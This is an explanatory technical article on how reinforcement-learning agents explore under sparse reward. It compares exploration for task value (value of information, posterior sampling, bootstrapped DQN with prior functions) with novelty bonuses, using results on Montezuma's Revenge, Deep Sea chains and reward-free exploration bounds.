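# Exploring for task value or for novelty when reward is sparse: what the experiments show

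## Two reasons to explore, and how to measure the difference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a web browser. At the start, it has no information about how the environment works, so it has to use some of its actions to find out, which is called exploration. The agent could have used each of those actions to collect reward by the best method it already has.

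An agent can explore only what might change its choice of how to earn reward, or it can seek whatever is unfamiliar. The difference matters most when reward is rare, because trial and error then turns up nothing to learn from. An agent that explores for the task stops when it has no open questions left about the task, while one that seeks novelty may keep exploring. A developer who prefers the agent that stops needs to know how much performance they would lose, and whether competitors who build novelty-seeking agents would pull ahead.

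### Learning from reward when there is little of it

At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (in a game, roughly what is on the screen), takes an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. The environment then moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is an episode. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Learning means finding a policy that brings in a lot of reward over the long run.

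Many agents do this by estimating action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, write it as

Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

where R₁ is the next reward, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes late reward count for less. An agent with the correct Q for the best possible policy would only have to take the highest-valued action in every state. A learning agent has estimates instead. When an action brings reward, the learning rule raises the estimate for that action, then for the actions that led up to it, and so on backwards.

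Reward is sparse when it comes only after a long sequence of correct actions. Until the agent reaches a reward, it has nothing to pass back to the estimates for earlier actions. The most common way to explore is dithering, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally takes a random one. In epsilon-greedy, a form of dithering, the agent takes the random action with a small fixed probability, epsilon. Each random action lasts a single step, and the next ordinary action may undo it.

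In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) calculate how many episodes dithering (exploring through random actions) needs in a simple case. Suppose the reward is N steps away and only one of two actions is right at each step. An agent that acts at random reaches the reward with probability (1/2)^N in any episode, so it needs 2^N episodes on average, which is 1,024 for ten steps and about 1.1 quadrillion for fifty. They note that dithering is also wasteful because the random draws ignore how uncertain an estimate is, so the agent keeps trying actions that its data have already shown to be bad.

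The agent needs deep exploration, which means following a consistent plan over many steps to reach something informative. The two approaches differ in what the plan aims for.

### Exploring for task value

Task-value exploration aims at settling which behaviour earns the most task reward, the reward that the environment pays for the task itself. Decision theory has an exact measure of how much an observation helps with this, the value of information. Let V^π be the task reward that policy π would earn. The agent does not know V^π, because it does not know which of many possible environments it is in; it has a probability for each of them. For an observation o that it might make,

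value of information = E_o[ max_π E(V^π | o) ] − max_π E(V^π).

The term on the right is what the agent can expect if it commits to a policy now. The term on the left is what it can expect if it sees o first and then picks the best policy given o, averaged over all possible values of o. The difference is never negative, because the agent could always ignore o and keep its old policy. It is zero when no possible value of o would change its choice of policy.

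*Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013, originally 1999) turned this into a rule for choosing single actions. The agent gains from learning an action's true value only if an action that looked inferior proves better than the current favourite, or if the favourite proves worse than the runner-up. In both cases the gain is the difference in value between the two actions. Averaging this gain over the agent's probabilities for the action's true value gives the value of perfect information about that action. The rule adds this number to the action's expected reward and picks the action with the highest sum.

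For example, an agent can choose between two doors. One always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 10 every time with probability 0.05, and otherwise never gives anything. The uncertain door's expected reward is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so an agent that must choose now takes the sure door and gets 1. If the agent knew beforehand what the uncertain door gives, it would open that door only when the reward is 10, and its expected reward would be 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45. Perfect information about the uncertain door is therefore worth 0.45 for one later choice.

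The agent can learn what is behind the uncertain door only by opening it, which gives up 0.5 in expected reward compared with the sure door. With one choice still to come, the information adds 0.45, so opening the uncertain door is worth 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. That is less than the 1 from the sure door, so under the rule the agent stays with the sure door. With two choices still to come, the information adds 0.90, which is more than the 0.5 given up, so the agent should open the uncertain door.

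Now suppose the agent is certain the second door pays nothing. The information from opening that door is worth 0, so the agent never opens it, even if it has no idea what the room behind looks like. Uncertainty about payment is not enough to make the information valuable either. If a third door pays some unknown amount between 0 and 0.9, the information from opening it is also worth 0, because no result would make the agent switch from the sure door.

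The rule of Dearden and colleagues looks only one step ahead, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies as its main limitation. An empty corridor may be worth walking down for what the agent can learn at the far end, but a measure that considers only the first step misses that value. In principle, the agent could solve this by planning over every possible future observation and every response to it. Osband and colleagues call the policy that does this the gold standard for exploration, but they set it aside because the computation grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

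Practical methods therefore approximate the aim without computing the formula. The most important here is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probabilities, and acts for a whole episode as if that hypothesis were true. (Randomized value functions are a variant that draws an estimate of long-run reward instead of a model of the world.) If each episode is one choice between the two doors, the agent draws the hypothesis that the second door gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.05, and then opens that door. This takes twenty episodes on average, and opening the door once settles whether the hypothesis is true. The procedure uses neither the number 0.45 nor the number of choices that remain, so the agent would take the same one-in-twenty chance on its very last choice, when information has no value. Like the formula, posterior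 sampling stops exploring once the agent gives no probability to the second door's being the better one, because the agent then never draws the hypothesis that would send it there.

### Exploring for novelty

Novelty-driven exploration changes the reward. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, write the reward on which such an agent trains as

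r = e + β·i

where e is the task reward, i is a novelty bonus that the agent computes for itself when it reaches an unfamiliar state, and β sets the exchange rate between the two. The learning algorithm handles the sum like any other reward. This is what makes the method attractive when task reward is sparse: there is something to pass backwards from the first new room onwards, long before the environment has paid anything.

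Nothing in i refers to the task. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) used a bonus that shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of visits. Suppose the earlier agent, which is certain the second door gives no reward, receives a bonus that follows this pattern, with β = 2, and has opened the sure door a hundred times. Opening the sure door again brings 1 of task reward and a bonus of 2/√101 ≈ 0.2, or 1.2 in total. The empty door brings no task reward but a bonus of 2/√1 = 2, so the agent opens it. A second opening would bring 1.41, so the agent opens it again. A third would bring only 1.15, so the agent waits until some 67 more openings of the sure door have reduced that door's bonus enough. A fourth would bring exactly 1, which is always less than the sure door's total, so the agent never opens the empty door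 a fourth time.

So the agent opens a door that it knows to be empty three times and gives up 3 points of task reward in the process. (With β at 1 or below it would never have gone at all, however often it had opened the sure door; the exchange rate is the designer's choice, and a good deal depends on it.)

To a task-value explorer, no observation can be worth more than the gap between what the explorer would earn with perfect knowledge and what it expects to earn now. That gap closes when the best policy is settled, even if most of the environment is still unseen. A novelty bonus can also fade, as it did in the example, but it fades state by state as each becomes familiar, and the number of unfamiliar states depends on the size of the world, not on the task. By the same arithmetic, an agent in a corridor with a thousand doors it knows to be empty would waste three thousand openings. Random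 network distillation, one of the most popular novelty bonuses, scores a state by how badly a neural network predicts a fixed random function of it. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that it is unclear how fast this bonus falls with repeated visits.

Even though the task limits its search, a task-value explorer has reason to search all of a large environment if reward could plausibly be anywhere in it. While it does so, an observer could hardly tell it from a novelty seeker. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) argue that an agent that has never seen a reward has no data on value, so something other than data must direct it. Their method keeps several value estimates and adds a fixed random function, called a prior function, to each, so that the estimates disagree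 wherever experience is missing. They note that the resulting agent seeks novelty even when it has observed no rewards. The method still belongs with task-value exploration, because the disagreement concerns value and shrinks as the agent gathers data on value. They object to counting visits because how rarely a state has occurred need not track how uncertain the agent is about the best action, and they show that the two differ even in a simple linear problem.

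### Montezuma's Revenge and the Atari rules

For about a decade, researchers have tested these ideas on Montezuma's Revenge more than on any other video game. In this Atari 2600 game, a small figure moves through a labyrinth of rooms, collecting keys and avoiding traps. It is one of several dozen games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard collection in which an agent sees the screen, controls the joystick and tries to raise the score.

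The first room contains a key, two doors and a skull. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the full route to the key: down a ladder, across to a pole, on to a raised platform, down a second ladder, left past the skull with a well-timed jump, and up a third ladder. The player loses a life by touching the skull or falling too far. The game gives no reward until the player has the key. The player must then go back to open a door. According to *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), each key works only once, so the player has to find another for the next door.

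Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, estimate that reaching the first key takes about 70 decisions. To finish the first level, a player must pass through at least 15 of its 24 rooms and collect three of its four keys, saving two of them until the third-to-last room.

With 18 possible actions at every decision, dithering fails. Many different action sequences reach the key, so the 2^N formula does not apply directly, but experiments provide strong evidence of the failure. DQN, the first agent to learn to play many Atari games from the screen with a neural network, scored 0 here in 2015 after the standard amount of training with epsilon-greedy exploration. A3C, another well-known agent of the time, also scored a steady 0, according to *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

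An agent that scores above zero on this game has reached the first key at least once. In the 2017 experiments with language guidance, an agent that got extra reward for reaching hand-picked locations consistently left the first room and averaged 400 points. Many agents stall near about 2,500 points, a score that every strategy except epsilon-greedy consistently reached in the 2019 comparison by Ali Taïga and colleagues. Researchers use 4,753 as the average human score.

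Agents' scores on the game still differ widely. In results published in October 2026 by Lintunen and Machado, the median run of DQN and of two of its stronger successors, Rainbow and IQN, ended at 0. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, reached 2,524. Lintunen and Machado's own agent, Wayfarer, reached 5,108. Wayfarer learns skills that last several steps, such as crossing a room, from the structure of what it observes, without using task reward. It then chooses among these skills by the task reward it expects from them, so it does not fit fully into either family. Its median is above the human reference, but its mean over the same five runs, 4,187, is below it.

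Scores like these can be interpreted only if the evaluation rules are known, and most of the rules in use go back to Machado and colleagues. The score is the undiscounted sum of the rewards in an episode. Experience is measured in frames, each a single image of game play, rather than in episodes, because a better player usually survives longer and so gets more practice per episode. The agent normally chooses an action once every four frames, so the customary allowance of 200 million frames gives it 50 million decisions, or about 38 days of continuous play.

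The last rule deals with memorisation. The original games contain no randomness, so the same sequence of joystick moves always leads to the same result, and a program can score well by storing a good sequence and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues built such a program, the Brute, which averaged 6,909 points on the game Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN. They then introduced sticky actions, which make the game repeat the previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25 at each step. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. A score on Montezuma's Revenge without sticky actions may therefore come from a memorised route.

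### Three measures of cost, and the need for a matched comparison

If exploring for task value sacrifices some performance, the loss can appear in three ways. The agent may need more frames or episodes to reach a given score. It may have a lower score after a fixed amount of experience. Or it may do as well on one task but worse on others, in which case the relevant measure is the number of tasks a method helps or harms.

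Theorists often combine experience and final score in a single quantity, regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned, summed over all episodes. Calculating regret requires knowing what the best policy earns. That is easy with two doors but seldom possible with a video game, so experimenters report experience and final score separately.

Different measures can rank the same agents differently. When Lintunen and Machado ranked their agents by average score over all of training instead of the last tenth, Rainbow and IQN swapped places. Success on one game is also a poor predictor of success on another. Wayfarer is far ahead of Rainbow on Montezuma's Revenge, but on Beam Rider, a shooting game, its median score is 5,168 and Rainbow's is 17,143.

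These numbers are weak evidence about exploration unless everything else is equal. Ali Taïga and colleagues complained in 2019 that published agents differed in their learning algorithm, the number of frames, whether they faced sticky actions, the games they were tested on and whether they could reset the game. They ran a matched comparison that changed only the exploration method and kept the same agent (Rainbow), 200 million frames and games. On Montezuma's Revenge, every bonus they tried scored higher than originally reported, mostly because Rainbow is a stronger learner than the agents used in the original work. Comparing the old scores with the new ones would therefore credit the bonuses with an improvement that came from the learner.

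The same caution applies to the results of 2026. DreamerV3 collects its experience from several copies of the game at once and learns differently from Wayfarer, so the gap between them does not show how much Wayfarer's skills help. Lintunen and Machado made a better comparison by running Wayfarer with and without its skills on ten games for 100 million frames. The skills raised the median result by a factor of 2.51 but the mean by a factor of only 1.21, so the size of an effect can be disputed even in a matched comparison. Such a comparison also holds only for the learner tested, since a bonus that greatly helps a weak learner may add little to a strong one.

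## Chain problems: where uncertainty about value is enough

In a chain problem, an agent must make one particular sequence of moves to reach a reward at the far end. The environment is small enough that an experimenter can calculate the best possible return and count the episodes the agent needs to find it. Finding the sequence is the only hard part, so the number of episodes mostly measures how well the agent explores. Task-value exploration works well on these problems, and one experiment compares it with a novelty bonus on the same chain.

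### Drawing a random value estimate

In posterior sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis and acts on it for an episode. A large environment allows too many hypotheses to assign each one a probability. In their 2017 work on randomized value functions, Osband and colleagues avoid this problem with randomized least-squares value iteration, which fits a value estimate to a noisy copy of the data. The resulting estimate is random but plausible.

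The agent stores each step it has taken as a record (s, a, r, s′): the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It adds a separate draw of random noise to the reward in every record.
2. It fits an estimate Q₁ of the reward to expect when only one step remains.
3. It fits Q₂ for two remaining steps, with r + max Q₁(s′, a′) as the target for each record, then Q₃ from Q₂, and so on up to the planning horizon.
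4. It plays the whole episode by taking the action with the highest final estimate, and adds the new records to its store.

In each fit, the agent also pulls the estimate's parameters towards a random draw from its prior, so the estimates vary even where it has few records. This procedure gives exact draws from the Bayesian posterior for a single regression with a linear estimate and Gaussian noise, but only approximate draws over several steps.

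A small example shows why the noise leads to deep exploration. Suppose an environment has four states, and the agent has tried every action a vast number of times except "down" in state 4, which it has tried once. Averaging noise of variance v over n records reduces its variance to v/n, so the noise is negligible everywhere except at that one action, where all of it remains. The estimate for state 4 is part of the target for actions that lead there from state 3, so the noise passes back to state 3 and from there to states further away. In an episode where the noise is positive, the agent sets out for state 4 from several steps away. The agent must use the same noise for a record throughout the fit, because if it drew new noise for Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, positive and negative draws would partly cancel before they reached the starting state.

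### Many estimates in one network

Refitting a large neural network before every episode would be slow. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) instead trains K value estimates as the agent plays. Each estimate is a separate output, or head, and the heads can share the lower layers of one network. At the start of each episode the agent picks a head at random and follows that head's highest-valued actions until the episode ends.

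The heads' estimates should differ where data are scarce and converge as data accumulate. To achieve this, the agent gives each record a random mask, a string of K zeros and ones that determines which heads train on it. If each entry is 1 with probability one half, each head trains on a different random half of the data. This is a form of the statistical bootstrap, which measures how uncertain an estimate is by recomputing it on resampled data.

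Each head also has its own target network, a copy that the agent updates only at intervals and uses to compute the max term in the target. This lets one head's high value estimate for a distant state spread back through that head's estimates to the start of the chain. If the heads shared one target network, they would all learn from the same estimates of future value.

Osband and colleagues tested the agent, which keeps one head for a whole episode, on chains of length N, with 2,000 episodes of N + 9 steps for each length. They also tested two agents with the same network, one that drew a new head at every step and one that followed the majority vote of the heads. Both failed on long chains, as did epsilon-greedy, while the agent that kept one head kept succeeding as the chains grew. All the agents that used several heads had comparable information about uncertainty, so the difference came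 from following one estimate for long enough to reach the end of the chain.

In another version of the chain, where a move to the right succeeded only half the time, bootstrapped DQN did about as well as a posterior-sampling algorithm that had the advantage of a correct table of the states.

### When every observed reward is zero

The bootstrap has a weakness that matters most when reward is sparse. If every reward in the data is zero, every resampled copy also contains only zeros, and each head learns to predict zero. The heads may also predict zero for places the agent has never visited, as if the absence of reward so far were evidence about the rest of the environment. If they do, their predictions agree, and the agent has no uncertainty left to act on.

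In their 2018 work on prior functions, Osband and colleagues illustrate this with eleven data points spaced evenly between −1 and 1. The value is 5 at the last point and 0 at the other ten. Some bootstrapped networks train on the last point and others do not, so their predictions spread out to the right of the data. To the left, where the neighbouring values are all 0, almost all the networks predict 0, however far the input is from the data. If an agent's networks agree on 0 in this way and moving carries a small penalty, the agent will learn to stay still.

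Bootstrapped DQN avoided this on the 2016 chains because its heads started from different random weights. Osband and colleagues were surprised that this was enough and warned that it "will not work in all situations". Training can easily remove the initial differences between heads.

The prior function makes the differences permanent. Each value estimate becomes a sum,

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + p_k(s, a)

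where p_k is a network with random weights that never change, and f_k is a network that the agent trains. Training adjusts f_k so that the sum fits the data. If the correct value of a familiar state is 0, f_k learns to output −p_k there and the sum is close to 0. In an unfamiliar state, f_k has had no training to cancel p_k, so the sum is a random number that differs from head to head.

These random numbers lead the agent towards unfamiliar states because the value of a state is the value of its best action. Suppose a state has two actions, and a head assigns each an independent random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The higher of the two values averages about 0.56. A typical head's estimate is therefore higher for an unseen state than for a familiar state worth 0, even though the prior function is not biased upwards for any action.

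Osband and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart with a pole that starts out hanging down. The agent loses 0.1 for moving the cart and earns a reward only while the pole is upright, balanced and near the centre. An epsilon-greedy agent, a bootstrapped ensemble without prior functions and D4PG, a leading algorithm for continuous control at the time, never earned a positive reward. The ensemble with prior functions learned the task, but its success depended on the size the designer chose for these functions. When they were small, the agent learned to leave the cart still and earn 0, while larger ones took longer to cancel through training.

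### The N-by-N chain

The standard test of deep exploration is a grid with N rows and N columns, usually called Deep Sea. The agent starts in the top left corner and falls one row per step. In each cell, one of its two actions moves it left and the other moves it right. Which action moves it right varies randomly from cell to cell, so the agent cannot succeed by repeating one action. An episode lasts N steps, and the agent can reach the bottom right corner only by moving right every time.

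Osband and colleagues use a version in which the corner contains either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, with equal probability. Each move to the right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N. The agent is assumed to know everything about the grid except which action moves it right in each cell and what is in the corner. The table shows how long different kinds of agent need to learn the best policy in their results; the figures for N = 20 follow from the formulas.

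| Exploration method | Episodes needed | For N = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | (N + 1)/2 on average | 10.5 |
| Optimism: assume treasure until shown otherwise | at most N | 20 |
| Posterior sampling | at most about 2N on average | 40 |
| Dithering | about 2^N | about 1 million |
| Seeking only information that the next step brings | may never learn | no limit |

An agent that seeks information only from its next step fails because it has nothing more to learn in the first cell once it knows which action moves it right there. Moving right again then brings a penalty and no immediate information.

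The 2018 experiment used neural networks that had none of this knowledge about the grid. Osband and colleagues always put a reward of 1 in the corner, so the best policy earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and every other policy earns zero or less. They ran an ensemble of 20 networks on grids from N = 5 to N = 60, with up to 500,000 episodes and five random seeds. They counted a grid as learned once the average regret fell below 0.9 per episode. This threshold is lenient, because an agent that never moves right has a regret of 0.99 and one success in about eleven episodes is enough to bring that below 0.9.

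The ensemble with prior functions was the only agent that could handle large grids. The number of episodes it needed grew roughly as N³, compared with 2^N for dithering. For N = 20, that is 8,000 against 1,048,576, a ratio of about 131. For N = 60, it is 216,000 against more than 10^18. These figures ignore constant factors, which the growth rates do not give, so they are not predictions of actual learning times. (For N between 2 and 9, N³ is in fact the larger number.)

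Osband and colleagues also varied how the ensemble kept its networks' estimates different. An ensemble with no prior mechanism and one that pulled its weights back towards their random starting values both beat epsilon-greedy but failed on large grids. This is good evidence that the prior function, and not just the use of twenty networks, explains the success.

### A count bonus on the same chain

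In an appendix, Osband and colleagues report testing a novelty-seeking agent on the same grids. The agent was a version of DQN with the square-root count bonus, β/√n(s) for a state visited n(s) times. On Atari, an agent has to estimate such counts because it rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Here, they gave it the true counts, so estimation error could not hurt it. The bonus agent still did much worse than the ensemble at every value of β they tried, across a range of values.

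They suggest that the bonus handles uncertainty poorly over many steps. Osband and colleagues had made the related point in 2017 that a bonus treats each state's uncertainty separately. Suppose a path passes through 20 states, and the agent's estimate for each has an independent error with standard deviation 1. Positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √20, or about 4.5. An agent that adds a bonus of 1 per state gives the path a bonus of 20. It therefore overestimates what it might gain from long paths through slightly unfamiliar states and spends episodes on them. A posterior sample avoids this because it draws positive errors for some states and negative errors for others.

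The result is evidence against this kind of bonus, but weaker evidence against seeking novelty in general. With N = 20, the agent can reach 210 cells. If it knew which action moved it right, it could visit them all in 20 episodes by waiting at the left wall for 0 steps in the first episode, 1 in the second, and so on up to 19, then moving right until each episode ended. So an efficient novelty seeker would find the reward quickly. The bonus agent failed because it did not learn to reach new cells efficiently.

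The comparison is also imperfect because the agents differed in more than their reason for exploring. The ensemble trained twenty networks, while the DQN agent had a single value estimate. The experimenters were also testing their own method, although they tuned the bonus agent.

Counting visits can also waste measurements when states resemble one another. In a linear bandit, the agent chooses a point x in d dimensions, and its expected reward is x₁θ₁ + … + x_dθ_d, where the d numbers θ are unknown. The agent can work out the value of every point by learning these d numbers, which takes about d measurements. A count-based agent treats a point as unfamiliar until it has tried something nearby, so it needs about (1/ε)^d measurements to come within a distance ε of every point. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 billion measurements instead of 10, again ignoring constants.

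The saving depends on the reward being linear and the agent using a linear model. It cannot explain the result on the grid, where each cell has its own input and the agent learns little about one cell by visiting another. But in a large environment with reusable structure, an agent that explores for task value can learn that a whole class of unfamiliar states is not worth visiting, while a count bonus would still send it to them.

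### How close value uncertainty comes to novelty

An ensemble with prior functions and no reward data is drawn to unfamiliar states, much like an agent with a novelty bonus. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, show that the resemblance goes as far as the formulas. Random network distillation trains one network, c, to cancel a fixed random network, g, and pays a bonus of

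i(s) = ‖g(s) + c(s)‖²

which is small where c has had enough data. In an ensemble with prior functions, f_k has to cancel p_k in just the same way wherever the correct value is 0. In both cases, the agent explores because a trained network has not yet cancelled a random one.

The two can still behave differently once the agent finds a reward. Suppose a head's value for an unseen place comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the best familiar alternative is worth 0, the agent will prefer the unseen place in half of its episodes. If the best alternative is worth 2, the agent will prefer the unseen place in one episode in 44, and if it is worth 3, in one in about 740. The agent nearly stops exploring, even though the place is as unfamiliar as before.

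A large enough task reward will also keep a bonus agent away, and the size of the prior functions acts much like β. The more lasting difference is how the uncertainty shrinks. An ensemble can become certain about the value of an unseen state by generalising from other states, and Osband and colleagues argue that it does so through features that matter to the task. A count bonus shrinks only with visits to that state or to states that look similar.

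How soon the ensemble stops exploring therefore depends on which values are plausible under its prior functions. On the 20-by-20 grid, no policy can earn more than 0.99. An agent with this limit built in can stop exploring as soon as it finds the reward, and it needs information about only the 20 cells on the diagonal. Random prior functions do not encode the limit, so the ensemble's heads can keep assigning high values to some of the other 190 reachable cells until the agent has visited them. Osband and colleagues used random prior functions throughout and left those that encode knowledge of the task to future work.

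Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested both kinds of agent without task reward on a 50-by-50 Deep Sea grid and in two other environments. They built all the agents on the same learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, which by itself explores only through randomness in its actions. On Deep Sea, random network distillation visited more of the grid than soft actor-critic did, but an ensemble with prior functions that followed one member per episode gave little benefit. In a spiral maze, the ensemble did well and random network distillation failed.

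This does not contradict the 2018 result, because the experiment used a different learning algorithm and measured how much of the environment an agent had visited, which is what a novelty bonus is meant to increase. The agents also had only 500,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes at N = 50, whereas N³ is 125,000. Still, the experiment shows that an ensemble with prior functions does not reliably explore well without reward, even in the environment where it had its best-known success.

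Part of the trouble, according to Diaz-Bone and colleagues, is that the prior function gets mixed up with the reward during training. The trainable part of the estimate has to learn from

r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

instead of from r alone, and the random difference acts as noise. Their own agent, DEVOTE, keeps the two apart. It estimates task value from task reward only, and it uses a separate network to predict how much uncancelled random output the agent will meet later on. It then adds the two. In two simulated robot tasks where an easy reward led agents away from a better one, DEVOTE earned more than random network distillation and the ensemble with prior functions.

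Diaz-Bone and colleagues present DEVOTE as a method based on uncertainty about value, but its exploration term shrinks as the agent visits states and actions, whether or not they are relevant to task reward. The term is closer to a novelty bonus than to task-value exploration, so DEVOTE's results do not show that an agent can explore without a novelty bonus.

### The price of being ready for any task

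Theory gives a more general comparison than the grid. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines a problem in which the agent first explores without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an opponent may have chosen, and must find a nearly optimal policy without exploring further. To succeed, it must have learned about every part of the environment that some policy can reach with more than negligible probability.

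Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, compare the number of episodes needed for this with the number needed for one known task. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best return. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the worst-case requirements are:

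| What the agent prepares for | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One given task | S·A·H³/ε² |
| Any task at all | S²·A·H³/ε² |

In the worst case, full coverage therefore takes S times as many episodes, or 1,000 times as many in an environment with 1,000 states. Jin and colleagues had already found a factor of S for environments whose rules stay the same throughout an episode. Ridel and Cohen prove that this factor is unavoidable when the rules may change from step to step.

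The extra factor arises because the environment is random. To evaluate an action for one task, the agent needs only a single number, the average value of the states the action leads to. To be ready for any task, it needs the probability of each of up to S next states, because a later reward function might depend on any of them. On a Deep Sea grid, an action taken in a given cell always leads to the same next cell, so one trial is enough to learn where it leads, and this reason for the extra factor disappears.

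Full coverage can be worth the extra episodes if the agent later has many tasks to do. An agent that explores separately for each of k tasks needs k times the episodes in the first row of the table, so the two approaches need about the same number when k = S. Jin and colleagues point out that designers often change a reward function repeatedly until the agent behaves as they want, and without full coverage each change would require new data.

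If the tasks come from a fixed list that is known in advance and not too long, the extra factor can disappear. Ridel and Cohen give an algorithm for this case whose guarantee has the same main term as for one task, plus a second term, S²·A·H⁴/ε. The second term is larger unless ε is below 1/(S·H). With 1,000 states and 20 steps, ε would have to be below 1/20,000 of the largest reward for a single step, so the guarantee gives the full saving only at extreme precision.

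Structure in the environment may also reduce the amount of exploration needed. *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) studies environments whose rules are a weighted mixture of known models, with d unknown weights. Its lower bound for reward-free exploration, of order d²/ε², follows directly from the bound for a known reward and has no factor for the number of states, S. This suggests that the factor of S is specific to environments in which each state has to be learned separately, although a lower bound cannot prove that little exploration is enough for coverage.

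These worst-case figures can be far from what happens in practice. For a small noisy chain with 15-step episodes, Osband and colleagues noted that a nearly optimal bound guaranteed only that an agent would have fewer than 10 billion poor episodes, but their agents learned within 2,000 episodes.

The factor of S also does not measure how much more experience an agent needs when a novelty bonus is added to a task reward, because that agent sees the task reward while it explores and does not have to prepare for every other task. Jin and colleagues note that some algorithms that deliberately send the agent to new states are provably efficient at learning a single task. Even for one task, the experience needed grows in proportion to S, because in the worst case the reward could be anywhere.

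## Bootstrapped DQN and its successors on Atari

Agents that use their uncertainty about value to explore solved chain problems that dithering agents could not. On Atari, the same kind of agent learned faster than dithering agents but made almost no progress on Montezuma's Revenge. The low score could mean that exploring for task value is the wrong aim when reward is rare, or that the neural network failed to learn from what the exploration found.

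### The 2016 comparison on 49 games

In 2016, Osband and colleagues ran bootstrapped DQN on 49 Atari games for 200 million frames each. The agent had ten heads, each estimating action values from shared image-processing layers, and it followed one head for a whole episode. They compared it with double DQN, a version that corrects DQN's overestimation of action values. Double DQN had the same network with a single head and explored by epsilon-greedy, so this was close to a matched comparison.

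Bootstrapped DQN needed less experience, reaching human-level scores 30% faster on average, and took less than 20% more computing time. Its best evaluation scores were no better overall than double DQN's. They were higher on 24 games, lower on 24 and level on Pong.

Osband and colleagues suggest that dithering does so well on most of these games because, in many of them, small rewards always lie along the way to the best policy. An agent that collects the nearest points is therefore already moving toward that policy and doesn't need to plan far ahead.

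All ten heads of bootstrapped DQN send corrections to the shared layers, which in effect raises the learning rate there and can make the agent settle early on a poor policy. Dividing the corrections by ten gave the best final scores but slowed early learning. On 14 games, the normalised reward collected over the first 20 million frames averaged 0.62 without the division, 0.41 with it and 0.35 for double DQN.

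An earlier agent with a novelty bonus averaged 0.37 on the same 14 games, against 0.29 for its own DQN baseline. This gain of 0.08 is similar to bootstrapped DQN's gain of 0.06 with the division and much smaller than its gain of 0.27 without the division. Because the two baselines differ, this is only a rough comparison between exploring for task value and exploring for novelty. On Montezuma's Revenge, all five agents scored 0.00.

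### Montezuma's Revenge and other games with rare rewards

Bootstrapped DQN reached the first key in Montezuma's Revenge after 20 million frames, or about four days of continuous play, while DQN earned no reward in 200 million frames. But Osband and colleagues write that their agent "does not properly learn from this experience". In its best evaluation period it averaged 100 points, the value of one key and about 2% of the human reference score.

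A later run did not reproduce even this. In *Improving the Diversity of Bootstrapped DQN by Replacing Priors with Noise*, Meng, Goodwin and colleagues (2022) trained their own version of bootstrapped DQN, with nine heads and a different optimiser, once on each of the same 49 games. It did not score on Montezuma's Revenge in any evaluation. These changes could explain the difference, but with only one run per game, so could luck.

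The table shows both sets of results on four games that researchers commonly class as hard to explore.

| Game | Human | Double DQN, best | Bootstrapped DQN, best (Osband and colleagues) | Bootstrapped DQN, best (Meng and colleagues) | Same run, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 709 | 286 | 2,000 | 70 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 158 | 1,813 | 15,100 | 0 |
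| Venture | 1,188 | 240 | 213 | 1,700 | 420 |

The two teams' best scores are not directly comparable. Meng and colleagues think the 2016 figures are probably averages, which would be lower than single best results.

The last two columns come from the same training run. On Private Eye, the agent scored 15,100 at its best but averaged 0 over five episodes at the end. Picking the best of many evaluations always overstates an agent's performance, but a fall to 0 means the agent no longer earned any of the reward it had once found. Osband and colleagues saw a similar drop on Frostbite. Bootstrapped DQN reached the second level much sooner than DQN, but its performance then crashed, which they blamed on instability in the network.

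### Keeping the heads different

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent receives only zero rewards until it finds the first key, so the heads' value estimates can all converge to zero, as they can on a chain. In 2018, Osband and colleagues tested whether prior functions, the fixed random functions that keep the heads' value estimates different, would help on this game.

The experimenters began with a stronger learner than in 2016, a distributed DQN agent with double Q-learning and prioritised replay, which trains more often on records that the network predicted badly. The heads shared their image-processing layers to save computation. They varied the scale of the prior functions and averaged three runs for each setting.

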